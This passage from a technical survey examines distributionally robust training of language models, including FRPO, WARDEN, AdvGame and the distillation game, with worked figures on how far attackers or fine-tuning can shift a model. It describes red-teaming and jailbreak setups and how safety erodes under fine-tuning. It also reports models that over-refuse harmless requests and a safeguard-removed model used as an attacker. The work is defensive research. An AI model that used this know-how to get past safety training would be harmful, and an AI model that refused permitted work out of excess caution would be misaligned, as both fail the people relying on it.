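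A network that fits every training example has a loss near zero in every group, so no reweighting of those examples can raise the loss, and the worst-case objective gives the network nothing further to learn. The network may still fail on new examples from the small groups. Sagawa and colleagues found useful differences between group DRO and ordinary training only when they stopped the networks from fitting all the data, either with a much stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training early. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent, for ordinary training and then for group DRO.

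| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

Waterbirds is a partial exception in the first row. The comparisons in the other rows somewhat overstate group DRO's advantage, because stopping early or penalising weights made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks. Group DRO still beat the best ordinary result for each task by about 26, 47 and 12 percentage points. Its average accuracy under early stopping was one to three points lower than that of ordinary training.

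*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) gives a theory for the first row (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average loss). It considers a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the input vectors, so the total change is always some combination of those vectors. If the vectors are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the data. Any reweighting method that drives the training loss to zero must therefore end at that combination, whatever weights it uses along the way.

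Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. They also show that mild regularisation does not help, because if the training loss ends below ε, the predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. Regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that reweighting, including group DRO, cannot improve on ordinary training for models with many more parameters than examples.

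The theory assumes linear or extremely wide models that train for a very long time. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but say that in real applications robust methods have generally failed to improve much on ordinary training, even when stopped early. Since the starting point and the examples determine where training ends, they recommend better pretraining, more data or a different loss function.

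How far this applies depends on whether the defender could fit all its training data. In the lock example it could not, because owners and burglars send the same text, so the weights still matter however many parameters the model has. A large model trained on a small set of safety examples until it reproduces each one would be closer to the theory's conditions.

### Worst cases made of bad sentences

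A further difficulty in language modelling is that some text is hard to predict however good the model is. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) wanted a model that would do well on restaurant reviews even if reviews were a small part of its training data. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, compared with 43 for a model trained on 10% reviews and 90% news.

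A straightforward robust method caps the density ratio over sentences and trains the model on the fraction with the highest loss. With that fraction set to 20%, perplexity exceeded 80 for every mixture of reviews and news. The highest-loss sentences were often disfluent and resembled no real source of text, and training on them made the model worse at ordinary language.

Oren and colleagues made two changes. They sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and let the attacker change only the topic proportions. They also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest loss any model could achieve on it, so the attacker favours topics on which the model could improve. Without the subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is inherently less predictable than restaurant reviews.

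With both changes, when reviews made up 10% of the training mixture, perplexity on reviews was 5.5 points lower than with ordinary training. On hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it was 4 points lower. A poor choice of radius did fairly little harm. When the training text was all reviews and no protection was necessary, the most cautious setting raised perplexity by about 2 points.

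In the lock example, careless senders contribute no shortfall after the subtraction, because both answers are worth 0.8 to them. The permissive answer falls 0.7 short of the best answer for burglars, and the cautious answer falls 0.1 short for ordinary senders. Judged by the worst average shortfall, the cautious answer becomes preferable at 0.256 nats instead of 0.189. The guarantee now limits how much the assistant loses by not knowing who is asking, rather than the harm itself, so a defender who has promised to keep harm below some level still needs the original values.

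### P-DRO and a generative attacker

To use topics or groups, the designer must know roughly how the data might shift. Michel and colleagues wanted to avoid this requirement without returning to an attacker that can single out any sentence. In their method, P-DRO (parametric DRO), the attacker is the generative text model described in the last section.

Write q₀ for the attacker's model after it has learned to imitate the training data, and q for its current version. The two players minimise

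defender: E_p[ (q(z)/q₀(z)) × loss(z) ]

attacker: −E_p[ exp(loss(z)/λ) ln q(z) ] / E_p[exp(loss(z)/λ)]

where z is a text with its label. As described earlier, the defender reweights real examples and the attacker imitates the ones with high loss. Neither formula contains the radius, so P-DRO gives up the certificate. Its attacker may leave the intended ball or fail to find the worst distribution within it.

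Michel and colleagues tested this relaxation on a small two-dimensional problem where they could also impose an approximate KL limit directly. Accuracy on the worse of two groups was about 50% for ordinary training, 58% with the explicit limit and 64% with the relaxed objective. The standard deviation between runs was 9 points with the explicit limit and 1 point with the relaxed objective.

They then tested three text tasks. The first is the film-review task in which "so," misleadingly signals a negative review. In the other two, DWMW17 and FDCL18, a classifier must detect toxic tweets; the datasets contain about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets respectively. The groups in these two tasks combine a tweet's toxicity label with its variety of English, which another classifier inferred. The attacker was a six-layer GPT-2-style model. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group, with average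 accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Film reviews | DWMW17 | FDCL18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 (95.1) | 53.2 (69.4) | 19.6 (81.6) |
| Worst case over topics | 5.2 (95.0) | 45.3 (61.7) | 16.5 (80.5) |
| Exponential tilting of examples | 28.1 (92.5) | 54.1 (70.5) | 17.5 (81.2) |
| P-DRO | 35.0 (84.2) | 69.1 (69.7) | 30.3 (79.9) |
| Group DRO with known groups | 67.7 (77.9) | 74.5 (65.8) | 55.2 (72.4) |

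P-DRO's most convincing result is on DWMW17, where it raised worst-group accuracy by nearly 16 points without lowering average accuracy. On the other two tasks its worst-group accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs, so its 7-point lead over exponential tilting on film reviews is uncertain. Training with known groups still did much better on film reviews and FDCL18. Topic-level robustness, which had worked for restaurant reviews, helped little here, presumably because the automatic topics did not match the groups that mattered.

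A stronger text generator was not necessarily a better attacker. Michel and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with a small recurrent network as the attacker. Its perplexity was 227, compared with 50 for the original attacker, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.7%. The two experiments searched over different training settings, so the change of attacker may not explain the improvement.

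Deciding when to stop training mattered at least as much. On film reviews, with fixed settings, the version with the best average validation accuracy got 0% on the worst group. Judging each version by its highest loss against the saved attackers within the KL limit raised this to about 32%, and using the true groups raised it to 51%. A small validation set with group labels may therefore be worth collecting, though it doesn't always help. With such labels, P-DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 30.3% to 47.6% on FDCL18 but fell from 69.1% to 63.1% on DWMW17.

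## Language-model training methods that use the ball

Summing over every text that a language model might produce is infeasible, so training methods estimate the worst case from a few sampled answers per prompt or train a second model to search for it. Most also tune a temperature or a penalty instead of setting the radius used in the theory, which weakens their guarantees.

### FRPO, a robust version of GRPO

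Sabbaghi and colleagues' FRPO (Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization) addresses the fine-tuning problem, in which the ball surrounds the model the defender is training. It modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the current model and scores each one with a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the second network that older methods train to predict the reward. To keep each step small, GRPO limits how much an update can improve the training objective by changing a token's probability, and it penalises divergence from a reference model.

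FRPO keeps this procedure but replaces the average reward with the tilted average from the dual formula. For a group of G answers with advantages A₁ to A_G, it maximises

−λ ln[ (1/G) Σ exp(−A_i/λ) ]

minus the usual penalty. Each term in the sum also carries a factor for how much more likely the updated model makes that answer, and this is how the objective responds to training.

Suppose a group has four answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.0, and λ is 0.2. The table gives the push on each answer's probability. A positive number means training makes the answer more likely.

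| Reward | GRPO | FRPO without its baseline term | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.400 | −0.005 | +0.195 |
| 0.8 | +0.200 | −0.014 | +0.186 |
| 0.6 | 0.000 | −0.037 | +0.163 |
| 0.0 | −0.600 | −0.744 | −0.544 |

GRPO distinguishes the good answer from the mediocre ones, while FRPO treats the top three almost alike and mainly trains the model to avoid the worst. It focuses on the worst answer because the worst-case fine-tuned model in the ball would produce that answer more often.

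The third column shows why FRPO needs a baseline term, which is unrelated to the baseline policy. Differentiating the tilted average gives every answer a negative push, so the model becomes less likely to repeat anything it has just sampled. The part of the push common to all answers has no effect on average, but in a small group it adds noise that grows with λ. When Sabbaghi and colleagues left out the baseline term, the model's choice of tokens became random and its answers became gibberish. The term adds λ (0.2 here) to every push without changing the expected gradient. With it, FRPO approaches GRPO as λ grows.

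The other correction reduces the upward bias that the logarithm gives to the estimated robust value. With G answers the error is about c/G for some constant c. The jackknife, an old statistical technique, recomputes the estimate with each answer left out in turn, and these estimates have an error of about c/(G − 1). Multiplying the full estimate by G and subtracting G − 1 times the average of the others cancels the error, since

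G · c/G − (G − 1) · c/(G − 1) = 0

The remainder is of order 1/G². Sabbaghi and colleagues used groups of eight. The correction made no visible difference to the training curves, but a model trained without it became more harmful during later fine-tuning.

Neither correction helps with answers that are never sampled. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight samples.

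### Fine-tuning the FRPO models

Sabbaghi and colleagues gave two open models, Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same safety training with GRPO and with FRPO. They rewarded safety on 1,000 harmful prompts and helpfulness on 1,000 harmless ones, to discourage the models from refusing everything. They tuned the penalty so that every model ended about 0.1 nats per token from its starting point. GRPO and FRPO did about equally well on safety at this stage.

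To choose λ, they used the mean-variance formula, which gives the best value as the standard deviation of the reward divided by √(2ρ). The standard deviation was about 0.07 by the end of training, so radii from 0.02 to 0.3 give λ from 0.35 down to 0.09. They settled on 0.2, which had also done well in a direct search and corresponds to a radius of about 0.06 under the formula. However, the formula's radius applies to whole answers, while the range of 0.02 to 0.3 comes from measurements per token.

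Those measurements include 48 ways of fine-tuning the Mistral models. The runs differed in their data (general instructions from the Alpaca dataset or school mathematics from GSM8K), their learning rate (over a hundredfold range), the number of passes through the data, and whether training changed all the parameters or only a small adapter. Most of the resulting models ended up between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from their starting points, and across this range the FRPO models kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO models. Helpfulness collapsed in the models that moved farther than 0.3 nats per token.

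Sabbaghi and colleagues conclude that the ball covers any fine-tuning that leaves the model useful. But an attacker who wants harmful answers on one subject may not care if the model gets worse at everything else.

They then measured safety on two public benchmarks, HarmBench, which gives the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful its answers are. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, FRPO models did better than GRPO models on both. In a wider comparison, FRPO models had the highest refusal rates on HarmBench and matched the best competitor, Llama-3-RR, on StrongREJECT. Llama-3-RR had been trained with a method that scrambles the model's internal response to unsafe requests. On GSM8K, FRPO again did better than GRPO, by a larger margin for Mistral than for Qwen, but Llama-3-RR did better than either. FRPO slowed the loss of safety on Mistral but did not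 stop it.

The Mistral model trained with FRPO learned the new task about as well as the GRPO model, so a failure to learn does not explain why it stayed safe. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the FRPO model solved 56.2% of the mathematics problems and the GRPO model solved 55.5%. Their scores on general knowledge and coding were also nearly the same. By contrast, Llama-3-TAR, which had been trained against simulated malicious fine-tuning, had a low harmfulness score mainly because it had lost most of its helpfulness.

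SAM looks for parameters where small changes do little damage, so its ball is in the space of parameters. Adding SAM to GRPO preserved more safety than GRPO alone but less than FRPO, which suggests that a ball over outputs adds some protection. Mixing safety data equal to 5% of the original set into the later fine-tuning helped FRPO further, but this requires the customer's cooperation, which FRPO itself does not.

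The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics problems, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 code examples. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and on MBPP+, a coding test.

| Mathematics training | MATH500 before code | MATH500 after code | MBPP+ after code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
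| FRPO, λ = 10 | 73.0 | 44.5 | 62.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 4 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| FRPO, λ = 2 | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, λ = 1 | 73.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.5 | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.2 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 61.7 |
| FRPO, λ = 0.1 | 71.6 | 54.6 | 61.7 |

The GRPO model lost 30.7 points in mathematics while learning to code, and the best FRPO model lost 8.5 while learning to code equally well. The reward's standard deviation was about 0.5 in this experiment, so the same radii as before give values of λ from about 0.65 to 2.5. The two best settings, λ = 1 and λ = 2, fall in that range, which supports the rule for choosing λ. The results are less orderly below that range, where λ = 0.2 did better than λ = 0.5.

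All of this later training used ordinary data: general instructions, school mathematics, code and, in one more experiment, ratings of helpfulness. None of it was an attempt to remove the safeguards. The results are therefore good evidence that FRPO reduces accidental damage, but they provide little evidence about whether it protects against someone who fine-tunes a model on harmful examples.

The theory behind FRPO guarantees that, for any λ, every fine-tuned model with an average divergence of at most ρ earns at least the entropic value minus λρ. To turn this bound into a certificate, the designer would need an accurate entropic value for the finished model at a stated radius. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead use the theory to choose an objective and judge the result with benchmarks.

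### The distillation game

FRPO protects a model from people who retrain it. Others can only collect its outputs, but they can use them to train a model of their own that imitates it, which is known as distillation. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a contest between a provider, who releases a "teacher" model, and a "student" that learns from it. The provider can make the outputs less instructive, but wants them to stay close to those of its original model. With u(x, y) for how much the output y to prompt x helps the student, the problem is

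min over π with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ρ₀ of [ max over q with KL(q‖π) ≤ ρ of E_q[u(x, y)] ]

with both divergences averaged over prompts. The provider chooses the released policy π from a ball around its original model, and the opponent then chooses q from a ball around π.

This q is the mix of outputs that the student in effect trains on after discarding some and giving others more weight, not the student model itself. KL divergence suits this opponent unusually well, because a student that can only filter the teacher's outputs cannot train on one the teacher never released. The radius then measures how selective the student is.

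Allouah and colleagues prove that, with finitely many possible outputs, the game has an optimal pair of choices. They also show that each side's best response to a fixed choice by the other is an exponential tilt, towards useful outputs for the student and away from them for the teacher. For any λ above zero, a student within radius ρ can gain at most

λρ + λ E_x[ ln E_π[exp(u/λ)] ]

so this work does prove a bound at a stated radius. The bound concerns estimated usefulness, though, and the student's eventual accuracy could be higher or lower than the estimate suggests. The experiments also set the strength of each tilt directly and never fix a radius.

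One existing defence, antidistillation sampling (ADS), estimates usefulness from the gradients of a small stand-in for the student. This is slow, so Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper measure: the log of how much more likely the teacher makes an output than the stand-in does. Tilting away from such outputs gives a weighted geometric average of the two models,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−γ) · π_stand-in(y|x)^γ

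which they call a product of experts (PoE). They apply it one token at a time. If only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives one of them 80% while the stand-in gives it 20%, the released model at γ = 0.65 gives it about 40%.

In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter teacher model solved mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter student model learned from its written reasoning. A passive student weighted all examples equally. An adaptive student followed the best response and gave more weight to examples whose gradients predicted more improvement. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the student's figures rounded.

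| Problems and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87.2 | 57 | 57 | 1.00× |
| GSM8K, ADS | 82.1 | 34 | 52 | 2.93× |
| GSM8K, PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49 | 1.64× |
| MATH, none | 61.8 | 15 | 15 | 1.00× |
| MATH, ADS | 61.2 | 9 | 13 | 3.85× |
| MATH, PoE | 60.1 | 9 | 13 | 2.33× |

ADS appears to lower the passive student's accuracy on GSM8K by 23 points. It lowers the adaptive student's accuracy by about 5 points, which is no more than it lowers the teacher's. Reweighting doesn't help when there is no defence, so the adaptive student's advantage comes from ignoring the examples that the defence has spoiled. Some of these are easy to spot, such as a solution that breaks off into one repeated word. Simple filtering also helped the student, but much less than reweighting did.

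The adaptive student is still a weak opponent because it sends no further queries and rewrites nothing, so Allouah and colleagues describe the leakage they measured as a lower bound. The inner maximisation was more useful to the provider as a test than as a source of defences. It showed that a defence tuned against a passive opponent had mostly caused that opponent to learn the wrong examples.

### Robust preference optimisation and WARDEN

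In both of these problems, the ball moves with the defender. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes WARDEN, whose ball has a fixed centre because it surrounds a set of training examples. Each example consists of a harmful prompt, a desired answer and an undesired one.

Preference optimisation, one way to train on such examples, teaches a model to favour one answer over another without first learning a reward. CAPO, an earlier method that WARDEN builds on, applies it while the model is under attack. Before each update, CAPO slightly changes the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model to make the undesired answer more likely. It then measures how much more strongly the model favours the desired answer than the original model did, and trains the model to move this margin towards a target.

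CAPO averages the loss over examples. WARDEN makes the preference optimisation robust in the DRO sense by taking the worst case over reweightings of those examples. In the notation used here, it minimises

λρ + (λ + δ) ln E_p[exp(loss/(λ + δ))]

over both the model and λ ≥ 0. This is the dual formula for a KL ball with a small extra price δ on divergence. The extra price keeps the calculation stable by preventing the effective temperature from falling below δ. It can lower the worst-case loss by at most δρ, which is 0.01 for the values that worked best on one model, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1.

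An attacker therefore acts at two levels, by altering representations and by changing how much each example counts. The altered representations are new inputs that appear in no dataset. CAPO limits the size of these alterations, while the KL ball limits only how much each example counts. At a radius of 0.1 nats, the hardest tenth of the examples can count as if they were about 26% of the data, and at 0.8 nats, 62%. Zhang and colleagues chose radii between 0.05 and 0.8 nats by testing which best balanced safety and usefulness.

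WARDEN was tested on four open models, with CAPO and with two related methods. One of the related methods, CAT, also trains on ordinary requests to discourage needless refusals. For the version that recalculates λ on every batch, the next table gives the average success rate across four kinds of attack and the score on harmless requests, both in percent.

| Model and base method | Attack success, base → WARDEN | Harmless requests, base → WARDEN |
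|---|---|---|
| Mistral, CAPO | 44.1 → 20.6 | 97.5 → 95.0 |
| Zephyr, CAPO | 22.6 → 12.1 | 97.5 → 47.5 |
| Llama 2, CAPO | 0.0 → 0.1 | 85.0 → 97.5 |
| Mistral, CAT | 10.0 → 5.8 | 100 → 95.0 |
| Zephyr, CAT | 7.5 → 6.3 | 90.0 → 97.5 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 10.6 → 6.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 6.3 → 4.5 | 100 → 100 |

CAPO produced a large improvement on Mistral with little loss on harmless requests. The improvement on Zephyr is similar, but the model's score on harmless requests (last column) fell by half, and a model that refuses more requests of every kind will also refuse more attacks. Most of the other differences are small, and the tests used only 40 harmful and 40 harmless requests, so one harmless request is worth 2.5 points.

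In an experiment on Mistral with CAPO, fixing the radius worked better than fixing the penalty. With the penalty λ held at 5, attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time, which is worse than CAPO without any reweighting. Learning λ gradually during training reduced this to 36.9%, and solving for it on every batch reduced it to 20.6%. Attacks succeeded least often at a radius of about 0.1 nats and more often at larger radii, where a few examples dominated the training.

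Zhang and colleagues prove that their formula equals the worst case, with the extra penalty included, over every reweighting within the stated radius. Each update applies the formula to one batch of training data, so the proof does not bound how the finished model behaves towards its users. A reweighting can only use examples already in the training data, and they acknowledge that the method does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

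### Attackers that write their own prompts

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, looks for new attacks by training a second language model to write them. Each round starts with a request that is either harmful or benign. The attacker rewrites the request, the defender answers the rewritten version, and a third model judges the outcome. The two players maximise

attacker: E[R_att] − λ KL(q‖q_ref)

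defender: E[R_def] − κ KL(π‖π_ref)

where λ and κ are both 0.1. The game is not zero-sum, for the reason given in the first section: an attacker that could win by provoking gibberish would give the defender little practice against persuasive requests.

The judge picks the better of two attempts instead of scoring each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they grade them. A standard model of such choices converts them into rewards, so that if the judge prefers one rewrite to another 73% of the time, their rewards differ by 1. With λ = 0.1, the attacker's best response then multiplies the odds of the better rewrite over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The penalty therefore limits the attacker very loosely, although a real training run may stop well short of the best response. The penalty mainly keeps the attacker's language readable. A separate rule does more to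 keep the attacker on the subject, since a rewrite that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it.

AdvGame states no radius and proves no bound over a ball. Paulus and colleagues argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each policy is a table of probabilities that can be set freely. The defender's penalty is averaged over the attacker's prompts, so the best answer to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. However, they assume that the best answer can depend on the original request as well as on the rewrite. A real defender sees only the rewrite, so the frequencies matter again whenever a harmful and a benign request are rewritten into the same words, as in the lock example.

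The equilibrium does not indirectly give a worst case either, because its attacker maximises its own reward. A different attacker at the same distance from the reference model could do the defender more harm.

In Self-RedTeam, a comparable 2025 method by Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both sides of a zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues object to the attacker and defender sharing parameters. Training the model to refuse harmful requests can also teach it to refuse to write attacks, and they argue that a model that can write good attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They ran into the first problem when Llama 3.1 refused to act as the attacker, so they had to use a version with its safeguards removed.

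The AdvGame experiments show how much each part of the method contributes. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of three fixed sets of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO and scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
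| The same, attacker not trained to win | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| The same, judge gives scores | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, no averaging of recent models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It differs mainly in using separate models and a non-zero-sum game, and it does clearly better only on WildJailbreak. Because the experiment makes both changes at once, it cannot isolate how much sharing parameters hurts. The larger gains come from comparing answers instead of scoring them, and from generating the training texts with a running average of recent models, which makes training more stable. Training against an attacker that never learns to win produces a defender almost as good on HarmBench, but WildJailbreak attacks succeed against it about twice as often. Searching for the worst case therefore helped, but less than the two improvements to the training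 procedure.

Paulus and colleagues also attacked the trained models with methods that adapt to each defender. Two of these methods write readable prompts, and their success rates against Qwen fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and from 48.8% to 10.0%. A third searches for strings of characters that need not make sense, and its success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than Self-RedTeam's 23.4%. Because the penalty discourages unreadable text, training gave AdvGame's attacker no incentive to produce such strings.

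Making the defender safer reduced its helpfulness more on Llama 3.1. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, close to Self-RedTeam's 72.8%. AdvGame preserved the model's general abilities much better than Self-RedTeam did. Llama's score on AlpacaEval, which rates how well a model follows instructions, was 29.9 originally, 32.8 after AdvGame and 13.1 after Self-RedTeam.

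Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, another attacker-defender method from 2026, rely on equilibrium theorems that put no limit on the attacker's divergence. These theorems cover attackers that any ball would exclude, but they apply only to a defender at equilibrium, which training may never reach. A bound over a ball does not require an equilibrium, but it holds only against attackers within the radius.

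## How divergence adds up over tokens, prompts and turns

Whether an attacker stays within a divergence bound depends on how divergence is measured. Work on language models measures it per token, per answer, averaged over prompts, or over a whole conversation. A bound that is strict on one of these scales can barely limit the attacker on another.

### The chain rule

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If h_t is the prompt plus everything before token t, then

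ln[q(y)/p(y)] = Σ ln[q(y_t|h_t)/p(y_t|h_t)]

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text y. KL divergence is the average of the left side over texts that the attacker's model q writes. Averaging the right side in the same way gives the chain rule:

KL(q‖p) = Σ E_q[ KL(q(·|h_t) ‖ p(·|h_t)) ]

The divergence of a whole text is therefore the expected sum of its per-token divergences. The attacker's model, not the baseline, generates the beginnings h_t in this average, which makes the sum hard to control. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, steer a model by adding vectors to its internal state just before it chooses each token. Their penalty on divergence leaves out how a change to one token changes the beginnings that later tokens follow. They prove that the penalty is accurate for small vectors, but their error bound has a term for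 every other position in the text, so it weakens as texts get longer.

A model's behaviour can change completely even when its average divergence per token is low. Suppose the baseline model begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time and always gives instructions after that word. An attacker that always begins with "Sure" and changes nothing else diverges from the baseline by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at the first token and by zero at all the others. Over a 200-token answer, the average is only 0.023 nats per token.

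### What 0.3 nats per token adds up to

Making an outcome with baseline probability P certain takes ln(1/P) nats of divergence. An attacker within a ball of radius ρ can therefore guarantee any outcome whose baseline probability is at least exp(−ρ). The table applies this to 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, the two ends of the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

| Answer length, tokens | Total at 0.02 per token | Lowest probability the attacker can raise to 1 | Total at 0.3 per token | Lowest probability the attacker can raise to 1 |
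|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 3 | 5% |
| 50 | 1 | 37% | 15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 60 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

At 60 nats, the attacker can make certain any response with a baseline probability above about 10⁻²⁶. One particular 200-token answer may well be rarer than that, but any harmful answer will do, so the relevant figure is the combined probability of all harmful answers, however they are worded. Nobody could confirm by sampling that a model gives a harmful answer less than once in 10²⁶ attempts, so a whole-text ball of this size guarantees almost nothing.

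Even at the lower figure of 4 nats, an attacker can raise the probability of a harm from a baseline of one in a million to about 34%.

A real fine-tuned model may be 60 nats from its starting point and still be harmless, because most of the divergence can come from phrasing and layout. But the ball contains every model at that distance, including those that differ from the baseline only in how often they do harm. Keeping a 200-token answer within 0.3 nats in total would require an average of at most 0.0015 nats per token, 13 to 200 times lower than the measured values.

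### FRPO's radius recalculated

This difference of scale matters for FRPO, the method that trains a model to withstand later fine-tuning. Its theory limits the divergence of whole answers, but Sabbaghi and colleagues use per-token values of ρ in their temperature rule, λ = standard deviation / √(2ρ). The second row of the next table repeats the calculation for whole answers, assuming a length of 200 tokens. This recalculation is not in their paper.

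| What ρ measures | ρ, nats | λ | Extra weight on an answer one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, as in the paper | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.09 | 1.2 to 2.2 times |
| A whole answer of 200 tokens | 4 to 60 | 0.025 to 0.006 | 17 to 57,000 times |

The rule is an approximation for large λ and is unreliable at 4 nats or more, so the second row shows only the direction and rough size of the correction. It is safer to start from the chosen λ and work back to a divergence per token. A λ of 0.2 corresponds to 0.06 nats, or 0.0003 nats per token over 200 tokens, which is 65 times less than the bottom of the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues measured.

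Their appendices give no reason for inserting per-token values. The proof of the dual formula there uses the probability ratio of a whole answer, as the main text does. FRPO divides each answer's contribution to an update by the answer's length, but this does not turn the limit into a per-token one, because FRPO still weights the answer by exp(−A/λ), where A is the advantage of the whole answer.

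Lowering λ to match the larger radius would probably not help. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried values down to 0.05 (about 1 nat per answer) in safety training and found that the models kept less of their safety once λ fell below its best value. FRPO also uses only eight answers per prompt, and with weights that differ by factors of thousands, one answer would determine nearly the whole update.

The measured benefit of FRPO does not depend on any of this, because the comparisons with GRPO used models that had actually been fine-tuned. The rule for λ is still useful for transferring a setting between tasks. The best settings imply radii ρ of 0.06 nats for safety and 0.03 nats for mathematics, which are close enough to suggest that the designer can treat ρ as a constant and fit it by experiment.

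The formal guarantee, the entropic value minus λρ, is much weaker. With λ = 0.2, the deduction is 0.012 at 0.06 nats, 0.8 at 4 nats and 12 at 60 nats. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is weak at 4 nats and vacuous at 60. A smaller λ could improve the guarantee at 4 nats if the designer could estimate how often the worst answers occur. At 60 nats, it would help only if those answers had a probability below about 10⁻²⁶.

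### Averaging over prompts

FRPO limits only the average divergence over prompts, so an attacker can concentrate all of the deviation on a small share s of them. The divergence on those prompts can then reach ρ/s, which is a hundred times the stated radius ρ when s is 1%.

Suppose 1% of prompts are dangerous, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in a thousand of them. A limit of 0.06 nats on the average divergence across all prompts allows 6 nats on the dangerous ones, which is enough to raise their rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 91%. If the same limit applied to each prompt separately, the rate could rise only to 2.6%.

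If a harmful answer is worth 0 and every other answer 1, the attack lowers the average reward over all prompts only from 0.99999 to 0.991. A designer could therefore have a valid guarantee of 0.99 on average reward for a model that fails almost every time on the prompts that matter.

If the designer limits only the average divergence over prompts, an attacker can concentrate it on the harmful ones. The attacker gains more from this when harmful prompts are a smaller share of the average. Half of the prompts in the safety training of Sabbaghi and colleagues are harmful, so concentrating on them only doubles the divergence allowed on each. Harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of most real traffic, so the increase there would be much larger. The designer can instead limit the divergence on each prompt, or compute a separate guarantee for the dangerous ones.

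The chain rule also shows how to cover an attacker who both fine-tunes the model and chooses what to ask it. The prompt x becomes the first step of the text:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q(x)‖p(x)) + E_q[ KL(q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) ]

The average in the last term now runs over the attacker's prompts. If the attacker makes dangerous prompts ten times as common, each nat of deviation on them uses ten times as much of the radius. A single ball of this kind covers combinations of the two attacks that neither a ball around the prompts nor a ball around the model would cover.

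### A total budget or a budget for each turn

In a conversation or a control task, the attacker acts repeatedly. The designer can limit the attacker's total divergence over the whole interaction or set a separate limit for each situation.

Research on robust Markov decision processes mostly uses separate limits. In such a process, the defender takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward r, and moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that an attacker can alter. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) puts a KL ball of radius δ around the transition probabilities for each pair of state and action. The combined set is *rectangular*, meaning that a deviation in one state uses up none of the allowance in another.

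Rectangular sets are popular because they allow the defender to solve the problem one step at a time. The value of an action satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × min over P within δ of E_P[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

and the inner minimum is the same KL problem as before, with the same search over a single number. In a conversation, the state would be everything that the participants have written so far.

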